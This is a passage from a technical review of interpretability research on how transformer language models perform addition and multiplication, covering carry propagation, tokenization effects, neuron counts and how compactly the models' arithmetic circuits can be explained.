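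Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". Both descriptions can be correct, but the list doesn't show that a single rotation explains all the pairs. They still needed the list to find the curve. They had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model tracks the line's length and the allowed width as separate quantities. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, of a type related to transcoders, and these divided the curve into very similar ranges, which suggests that the features are not arbitrary slices.

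Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show in theory that a dictionary can capture a curve either with a small group of features that together span it or with many features that each cover a stretch of it. The features for last digits and rough sizes in Haiku look like the second case. Ameisen and colleagues see them as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J. However, some of Haiku's features, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 95, don't fit any simple wave, so circles probably wouldn't explain all of the features.

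### A test on a known circuit

No one knew in advance the right description of how the model adds 36 and 59. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* therefore tests cross-layer transcoders on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already analyzed in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that, for any starting year, lower the logits of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

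The Goodfire researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active at a time. It reproduced the model's predicted token 59 per cent of the time. They built an attribution graph for the prompt with 1711, selected the most influential features, and measured which years each feature promotes for every possible starting year.

The learned features were relevant, but they did not show the same general comparison. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 promotes years after 12, most strongly those after 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14. A third contributes only when the starting year is exactly 11, which makes that feature look more like a table entry than a comparison. One fairly influential feature even favors small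 numbers. Others were for multiples of 5 and for even numbers after odd ones. The feature for even numbers after odd ones also fires in phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

From this list alone, a reader would probably not have guessed that GPT-2 small has neurons that compare years across the whole range. But the test was not entirely fair to the method, because the researchers chose features using a single starting year, which favors features specific to numbers near 11. They suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured each feature's direct effect on the logits separately, although features can depend on one another. In ordinary text, for example, the feature that seemed to ignore the starting year was most active just before the largest year in a series.

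## Longer numbers, carrying and multiplication

Most of the experiments so far used sums whose answers fit into one token, so the model produced all the digits at once. A longer answer takes several tokens, which the model writes from left to right. Carries travel from right to left, so the first token can depend on digits that the model has not yet written.

In 4,567 + 5,433, the units add up to 10. The carry turns the 9 in the tens column into another 10, and the same happens in the hundreds and the thousands, so the answer is 10,000. If the second number were 5,432, no column would carry and the answer would be 9,999. A model that writes one digit at a time therefore has to account for all four columns before it writes the first digit.

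Few sums require following a carry through three columns. A column passes on an incoming carry only if its digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. Three particular columns all add up to 9 in only one in a thousand random sums, so a model can do well on random sums without learning to do this.

Writing the units first would make the task easier. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that a model can then work out each carry from the neighboring column. If the digits there add up to 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and passed to the next column, while a 9 means that no carry came in.

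### Small models that learn to carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit has its own token, and the model outputs the answer from left to right. Its training included 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it can't have memorized them all.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads attend to its column and the two columns to the right. The first head supplies the last digit of the column's own sum. The second indicates whether the next column adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. The third indicates whether the column after that produces a carry. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest, but did not test, that the MLP layer has memorized the right digit for each.

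The method fails when a carry comes from further away, as in 445 + 555. In 4,567 + 5,433, it would give 9 as the thousands digit instead of 0, because the carry starts in the units column and the method uses only the thousands, hundreds and tens.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, solved this problem with a second layer. They trained 44 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Before writing the first answer digit, the addition models sort the columns by whether they carry. For 4,567 + 5,433, the result is:

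| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 5 | 5 + 4 | 6 + 3 | 7 + 3 |
| Carry, judging by this column alone | Possible | Possible | Possible | Certain |
| Carry, given the columns to the right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry out of the thousands column supplies the leading 1.

Quirke and colleagues describe the step from "possible" to "yes" as a chain that starts at the units. A two-layer model adding 13-digit numbers can hardly work through such a chain one column at a time, because attention can move information between positions only twice. It could instead weigh all the columns at once, because the leftmost column that does not add up to 9 determines whether the answer has a leading 1.

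The evidence for the three categories is good. In a five-digit model, the outputs of the relevant heads form three clusters that match the categories. Replacing a component's output with its average caused errors in the answer digits that the account predicts. All fifteen two-layer addition models contained the same subtasks.

Out of a million sums, the one-layer model gets about 12,600 wrong, while the two-layer addition models for numbers of up to 13 digits each get at most three wrong. The 14-digit model gets 199 wrong, and the 15-digit model gets 10 wrong. Models that also subtract are less consistent. Most of those that started from the weights of an addition model do both tasks very accurately, and they reuse many of the addition components for subtraction. But one 11-digit model of this kind gets about 11,000 additions in a million wrong.

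Transformers can therefore learn a precise method for carrying, and their design does not limit them to heuristics. However, these models had favorable conditions. They learned only arithmetic, every digit had its own token, and the researchers added examples with long chains of carries.

### How far ahead pretrained models look

Pretrained language models seem to use a shortcut instead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that these models consider only one column beyond the digit they are writing. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that ignores the units can't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

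They tested this on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token. Both models showed the pattern that the shortcut predicts. The models had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not a carry came from the units. They did well on the other sums, including those in which the tens column produced a carry by itself.

The researchers also calculated that the shortcut should get 97.4 per cent of first digits right, close to what they measured. They reasoned that a column can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the sum is 9. This treats the sums as equally likely, but a sum of 9 comes up in about a tenth of random cases, so the shortcut would get about 95 per cent. After one worked example, Gemma reached 98.0 per cent and Mistral 97.5, so the models probably have some information about the units too. Probes support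 this, since they recovered the units digit at this stage up to about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Adding more numbers makes the shortcut less reliable because carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds column is 2 or 3, depending on the units. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell with each additional number, roughly as expected from the shortcut.

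In Llama 3 8B, probes can read every digit of an answer that fits into one token. With six-digit numbers, the model writes the answer as two tokens and has a similar problem carrying from the second to the first. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds to reach the first token. The model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

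### Carries that researchers can read but not control

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes to detect carries in Llama 3 8B Instruct during three-digit addition. By layer 19, the probes were almost always right for the units, tens and hundreds. Other probes could detect the sum at the same layer, so the carries may be a by-product of the answer rather than a step towards it.

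In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the neurons for one digit position also control the carry. They copied the activations of Llama's units neurons from "347 + 415 =" into "347 + 231 =". The units digits then sum to 7 + 5 = 12, so the answer should change from 578 to 582 if these neurons also control the carry, and to 572 if they do not. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units neurons therefore do not pass on the carry, and the model must handle it elsewhere or do without a separate carry, as the Clock algorithm does.

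Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change carries while Olmo 3 7B was writing out an addition step by step. Dalton used pairs of sums in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer, searched the model's activations for directions that hold the carry, and swapped the values along them between the two sums. This gave the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of cases in the finished model and 1.6 per cent in a version from an earlier stage of training. Copying whole activations from just before the relevant column failed in all 64 attempts. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, so these failures don't prove that the model lacks a usable carry.

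### How tokenization changes the task

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen models use one token per digit, while both Llama 3 and OpenAI's latest open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. This difference affects what a model has to compute in one forward pass.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effect of how a model reads numbers from the effect of how it writes them. They trained small transformers from random weights on three-digit addition, with the units written first. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best versions for each combination, and the answer digits that probes could read at the equals sign:

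| Operands | Answer | Accuracy | Readable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three |

How far ahead a model computes depends on how it writes the answer. A model that writes one digit at a time has computed only the next digit. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the output format also drives accuracy, but the last two rows suggest that the input format matters too.

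The same difference appears in pretrained models. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time from the left, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit when the model was about to write that digit. The group for the tens digit was large in only four layers, and they found no group for the units digit. The findings about Llama and GPT-J, which produce a whole sum in one step, may therefore not apply to models like Gemma. Fu and colleagues found that tokenization also affects whether models trained only on addition form number circles.

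Tokens of several digits also make it harder to align numbers for addition. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 4567 becomes 456 and 7, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. To add them, the model has to work out which digits belong in the same column, which depends on each number's length. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that grouping digits from the right, or splitting numbers into single digits, makes models more accurate.

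### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Multiplication takes more information for each digit. In 12 × 34, the units column contains 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and the hundreds column 1 × 3 = 3. Adding the carry from the right gives the running sums 8, 10 and 4. The last digit of each running sum goes into the answer, 408, and any remaining digits carry to the next column. When both numbers have four digits, a column can contain four products, plus a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

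In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres and colleagues trained small transformers on such products, written with the units digit first. After ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer model got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the complete answers. It never learned the fourth to seventh digits from the right. When they changed a digit in one operand, the model's scores for the middle digits did not change as they should have. A twelve-layer model did no better.

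The same two-layer design reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers included written steps in the training examples and then gradually removed them. In this model, the first layer's attention heads pick out pairs of digits and store information about them at earlier tokens. The second layer collects the pairs it needs for the current column. The multiplication probably happens in the MLP layers, because each head only averages the two digits' vectors.

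Bai and colleagues then trained the model without written steps, but also trained two heads in the second layer to predict the running sum of each column. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy. The network was therefore large enough to represent a solution, but ordinary training had failed to find one.

Putting spaces between digits can also help. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer model on the same kind of multiplication, using a million examples chosen to include many carries. The model got 1 per cent of the answers right without spaces, and 78, 80 and 89 per cent in three runs with them. The researchers suggest that each space gives the model a position where it only has to predict the next digit. The extra positions might also help by allowing more computation.

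In the model with spaces, the carry into a column appears as an angle on a ring. For the thousands digit, the researchers replaced the vector at the preceding space with one from another multiplication, which had a different carry but nearly always the same sum of products in that column. When they did this one layer before the end, the digit changed to match the new carry 84 per cent of the time. The vector might hold the running sum instead of the carry alone, but replacing it controlled the digit far better than Dalton managed in Olmo. Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between their result and the bag of heuristics, because the pretrained models in that work had never trained on a format that gives the carry its own position.

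*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently require information from distant digits. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbors. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test.

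The result shows that a simple local rule is enough, but Wei's network was given the products in its grid and the correct result of each update during training. It also needed 4,106 updates for the longest numbers, while a transformer has the same number of layers for every input.

### Writing out the steps or calling a calculator

In normal use, a model can solve harder mathematical problems than a single forward pass allows, because it can write out its work. Each token gives it another forward pass, and it can read earlier results from the text instead of holding them all internally. The multiplication model of Satariyan and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy when it could write intermediate steps.

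Written steps improve accuracy only if they are good. Dalton compared versions of Olmo from three stages of training after pretraining, using sums for which the model finished its response both with and without written steps. Only the final version, which had also trained on problems with checkable answers, did significantly better with steps, by 6.2 percentage points. The two earlier versions were more accurate when Dalton gave them the final version's steps than when they used their own. On six-digit sums, however, the final version often failed to stop writing.

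A model can also leave the calculation to other software. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may do this. *IGC* instead builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B.

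## How short can a faithful explanation be?

Researchers have published three counts of the neurons that matter most when a model answers a sum in one pass: 3,200, 4,587 and 28. Each count comes from a different kind of experiment, so the smallest is not a refinement of the other two. The length of an explanation also depends on how many neurons one description can cover. Thousands of neurons that share a description can take less space to explain than thirty that each need their own.

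### Three counts from three experiments

GPT-J and the two Llama models in these experiments differ in design, but each has exactly 458,752 MLP neurons. The three counts are therefore about 0.7, 1 and 0.006 per cent of the same total. The table compares the experiments and gives the main gap in each account:

| | 3,200 neurons | 4,587 neurons | 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
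| Task | One list for each of four operations, numbers up to 300 | Addition, numbers up to 99 | Addition, numbers up to 100 |
| Basis for choosing neurons | Effect on the answer when patched | Effect on the answer, estimated from gradients | Direction of the output vector |
| Layers with neurons removed | The last 16 | All | Layer 18 only |
| Value given to removed neurons | Average | Average | Zero |
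| Score | Logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit | Right answers | Right answers |
| Result | High faithfulness | 80% | 86.4%, compared with 94.6% intact |
| Main gap | How neurons come to respond to properties of the result | How two helices become one | What the other layers add |

All three counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons per layer, which already gave high faithfulness. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the top 1 per cent. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons using a threshold that they suspect missed some.

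The number of layers cut makes the largest difference to how many neurons an explanation needs. With only 28 neurons left in layer 18, Llama keeps about 91 per cent of its accuracy on addition. If the same loss occurred in each of sixteen layers and the losses multiplied, only about 23 per cent of the accuracy would remain. A list long enough for one layer can therefore be much too short for a test that cuts sixteen layers at once. The fairest comparison with the 28 is the figure of 200 neurons per layer, but that figure comes from a test in which fifteen other layers were also reduced.

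The scores are also hard to compare. Nikankin and colleagues' measure of faithfulness can stay high even when the answer is wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a stricter measure, the share of right answers. Their patching experiments used only sums that the intact model gets right, so the 80 per cent probably means the reduced model got one in five of those sums wrong.

Keeping only a set of neurons and removing that set are also different tests. With the 28 neurons removed, Llama still gets 24 per cent of additions right, so other neurons can do some of the addition. A complete explanation would have to include them, however well the 28 perform alone.

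### Neurons compared with learned features

Many interpretability researchers have considered neurons poor units of explanation and trained autoencoders or transcoders to find better ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The score was the difference between the two verbs' logits.

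They measured both faithfulness and completeness, the share of the score that remains when the circuit is set to its average and everything else keeps working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Llama still gets 24 per cent right without the 28 addition neurons, so those neurons are not a complete circuit in this sense.

Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector, although nothing in the model's design makes those particular directions meaningful. The activations are more natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Switching to them made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

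Arora and colleagues then improved the estimate of each neuron's effect. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and noisy. Their method treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants and needs only one gradient calculation. With it, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

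This does not mean that grammar needs a sixteenth as many neurons as arithmetic. The grammar task is a choice between two verbs, while adding two numbers below 100 has 199 possible answers. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron once for each token position where it matters, whereas the 3,200 arithmetic neurons all act at the last position.

A list of neurons leaves out the connections between them, which are far more numerous. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need good ways to group them. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) gives some reason to think natural groups exist. It reports that related concepts, such as the weekdays, share a core set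 of neurons and each have a few neurons of their own.

### What the neuron method finds in addition

Arora and colleagues also applied their method to addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose estimated effect on the output separates sums ending in that digit from all others. They scored each neuron by the probability that its effect is higher on a random sum ending in the digit than on a random sum that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance, and scores near 0 or 1 mean the effect separates the two groups well.

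For every last digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. The strongest neuron on the list responds to sums ending in 2. It supplied only about 3.7 per cent of the total logits of the leading candidates on those sums, and almost nothing on other sums. Most of the other neurons supplied between 0.3 and 2 per cent. These results confirm that the answer consists of many small contributions, some of them very selective.

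The researchers repeated the search for remainders after division by other numbers to check for false positives. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no factor in common with 10, all neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron distinguished odd sums from even ones, and one in the last layer depended on whether the sum was divisible by 5. We would expect these results from a model that uses decimal periods to add.

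The check matters because methods of this kind can find meaningless patterns. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for how many it made. The program that labels heuristic neurons also makes many comparisons, trying hundreds of rules on each neuron. Running it on an untrained copy of Llama would show how many labels arise by chance.

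In the lists that Arora and colleagues publish, seven neurons appear under two last digits, and each time the two digits are neighbors: 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 5 and 6, 6 and 7 (twice), 7 and 8, and 8 and 9. The paper does not discuss this pattern, but seven random pairs of digits would all be neighbors less than once in 10,000 times. The pattern fits neurons that each cover a stretch of a circle or a line, but not neurons that memorized unrelated cases.

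The neurons for tens digits were less precise, and the researchers suggest that many of them track the approximate size of the sum instead. One of them, neuron 5338 in layer 19, appears under the tens digits 2 and 7. A single wave with period 50 could explain both, because the numbers from 20 to 29 and from 70 to 79 fall in the same part of its cycle. Described only in terms of digits, the pairing looks arbitrary.

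### How well one description fits one neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to treat most neurons as mixtures of unrelated concepts. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

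Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored, and treats them as a rough guide. Many neurons that seem to have several jobs have a single job that has spread to related cases. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Describing each pole separately also makes sense for the addition neurons. The negative pole of neuron 10436 in layer 28 supports sums ending in 7, and its positive pole is associated with sums ending in 6. A description that ignored the sign would combine the two.

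Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short descriptions of neurons work. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model then used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

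Tigges and colleagues also replaced a single neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. GPT-J kept a similar share of its performance, 75 per cent, with Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas, but that test replaced the inputs of thousands of neurons together, so errors in the formulas could add up.

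A short description can also fit a neuron's behavior on ordinary text but miss its role in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues looked up existing automatically generated descriptions of their addition neurons. Neuron 10677 identifies sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its description mentions the word "and" before items in a list. The description for the negative pole of neuron 10436 is closer, because it mentions years that end in 7. Neither describes a role in addition, so descriptions with a high average score can still fail to explain a particular computation.

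*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the directions in which the network's activations vary most. But AlexNet may be a poor guide to current models. Cammarata found that adding newer architectural features to a similarly old image network made it much easier to interpret without making it larger.

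### Facts that are spread out but readable

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" in two contexts that have little in common: when the model recalls the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

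Researchers found that a model usually keeps giving the right fact until they change many of its neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret most of the contributions. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but readable. A computation can therefore involve many neurons and still consist of parts with short descriptions.

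A collection of related concepts gives a fair idea of how a model recalls a name, but arithmetic is harder to explain in this way. Neurons for even numbers, for numbers near 160 and for a tens digit of 5 explain the answer 158 only if their strengths are right, because 156 and 168 also fit most of these rules.

The studies of grammar, facts and ordinary text are therefore evidence about arithmetic only by analogy. They make it more plausible that arithmetic neurons have short descriptions, and they weaken the general argument that neurons are too tangled to study. Only the experiments on sums can test whether those descriptions, taken together, give the right answer.

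### The share of neurons and their number

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons the model needs for ordinary text. For each token, they kept only the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose, removing the other 92.2 per cent. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

Unlike the lists for arithmetic, this selection changes with every token. An explanation of any single prediction can leave out most of the model's neurons, but the result does not show that the model could do without 92 per cent of them, because a neuron left out for one token may be among the strongest for the next.

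The average loss is also a weak test of arithmetic. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the model predicts these tokens about as well as other tokens. If the loss on these answers doubled, the average would rise by only 0.1 per cent. A model could therefore become much worse at sums while staying well within the 2.9 per cent.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the result depends on a model's size. It covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights and finds how many neurons each has to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which use all their MLP neurons on every token:

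| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, but the share needed falls only from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, so explaining one of its predictions neuron by neuron would mean describing about twenty times as many neurons.

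Part of the increase may come from how the test sets its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount and the test is stricter for them. The explanation also need not be longer if the additional neurons follow rules that the smaller model already has. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat a falling percentage as evidence that models are becoming simpler.

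The reply also questions the figure of 320. In the Goodfire experiment, Tigges and colleagues had left intact one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule. Ranking all active neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent.

Neither study measures how the number of neurons needed for addition changes with model size. The knockout experiments by Nikankin and colleagues covered both Llama 3 8B and 70B, but they do not give the smallest number of neurons each model needs.

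### How the choice of text affects the result

Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum author testingthewaters argues that explanations are most valuable when they predict a model's behavior in new situations. On familiar text, a reader may be able to predict it from the prompt alone. The author proposes harder tests, including nonsense, unusual tokens, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safeguards.

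Researchers can test a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they won't miss any unusual case in that range. But they have usually chosen short prompts with single-token answers, and they have often tested only sums that the model gets right. Both choices make the computation look more regular than it may be in normal use.

Evidence from other formats supports this concern. Naganna and colleagues found that the same neurons do much of the computation when a sum appears in symbols, a word problem or Python code, but fewer than a third of them followed exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. An explanation of "120 + 16 =" may therefore need different rules, though possibly the same neurons, to explain a word problem about apples.

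### Why the rules might not get any shorter

The argument that a language model's arithmetic has no short explanation is based mainly on how untidy its heuristic neurons are. Their rules overlap, many rules have exceptions, and some neurons follow no recognizable rule. If these details affect the answer and have no common pattern, a faithful explanation has to include them.

The exceptions can take up a lot of space. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for most subtractions with an even first operand, but not for 226 − 68. We can estimate how much space such exceptions take for a neuron labeled "result between 150 and 180". The labeling program selects the roughly 4,200 subtractions, out of about 45,000, on which the neuron scores highest. Specifying this selection without any rule takes about 20,200 bits, or yes-or-no choices. If only 60 per cent of the selected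 subtractions fit the rule, the minimum for a label, then the rule and a list of its exceptions take about 14,200 bits, which is only about 30 per cent less.

That estimate assumes that the exceptions have no pattern. If the neuron also responds to the last digit, a second rule could account for many of the exceptions. Many neurons have several labels, and some fit their rule much better than the threshold requires. Even so, the estimate shows why labeling 91 per cent of the neurons does not mean explaining 91 per cent of the computation.

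Overlap between neurons is weaker evidence against a compact explanation. Llama still gets about two thirds of a rule's sums right without that rule's neurons, which could mean the model has accumulated redundant shortcuts. But the neurons that approximate an integral in small networks also overlap, and one formula describes them all. About half of the neurons on a circle are active for any given input, and the network can lose a few without much harm.

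About 290 of the 3,200 neurons for each operation have no label. Their activation patterns may be irregular, or the list of rules may lack the right terms for them. For example, a program whose rules could refer only to single digits would have to give neuron 5338 in layer 19 two separate rules or none, although one wave with a period of 50 might describe it.

Multiplication is better evidence that some of the rules have no common form. The neuron for multiples of 13 doesn't fit decimal periods, and on multiplication and division, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than a standard statistical summary. So far, researchers have found nothing for these operations like the set of periods that the addition rules share.

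### How much a shared formula saves

Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula is the best evidence that addition can be compressed, because it uses the same four periods for every neuron. Each of the 4,587 neurons also has 27 constants of its own, for a total of 123,849. The same neurons read the residual stream through about 18.8 million weights. The formula is about 150 times shorter than the weights it replaces, and it keeps about three quarters of the performance.

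That is a large saving, but more than 120,000 constants is still a long explanation for a person. A table of the answers to all 10,000 sums would be shorter, and "a + b" is shorter still, but neither predicts what any neuron does. An explanation of the mechanism has to predict the neurons' activations and show how they produce the answer, so its length is only meaningful relative to the weights or activations it accounts for.

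A much shorter explanation would need a rule for the constants. The small networks for modular addition have such a rule, because the neurons on each circle have roughly evenly spaced phases. Stating this rule takes no more words for five hundred neurons than for fifty. No comparable rule is known for the constants in GPT-J. If they vary without a pattern, each neuron makes the explanation longer, even though all the neurons use the same periods.

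A shared rule does not have to describe every neuron well. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the lead of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the rule's prediction for each neuron is off by 0.1. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the predicted lead is off by about 1. If they all point the same way, it is off by 10 and the rule is useless. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from scores for individual neurons, so they have to replace many neurons with the rule's predictions at once.

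The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama would be a good place to try this. For each neuron, we could use two strengths and two phases to describe what the gate vector reads from the two operands, and do the same for the up vector. Adding a constant for each vector, a period, and an angle and length for the output makes 13 numbers per neuron, or 364 in total, compared with the neurons' 344,064 weights. The description would also need the directions of the circles in the residual stream, but the neurons share those.

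The experiment would replace the 28 activations with the values that these numbers predict and set the rest of layer 18 to zero. With the real activations, Llama gets 86.4 per cent of the additions right. If accuracy stayed close to that with the predicted values, the description of this layer would be both short and faithful. A sharp fall would mean that the details the waves omit matter. One known omission is that the two parity neurons, unlike a pure wave of period 2, do not respond when both numbers being added are odd.
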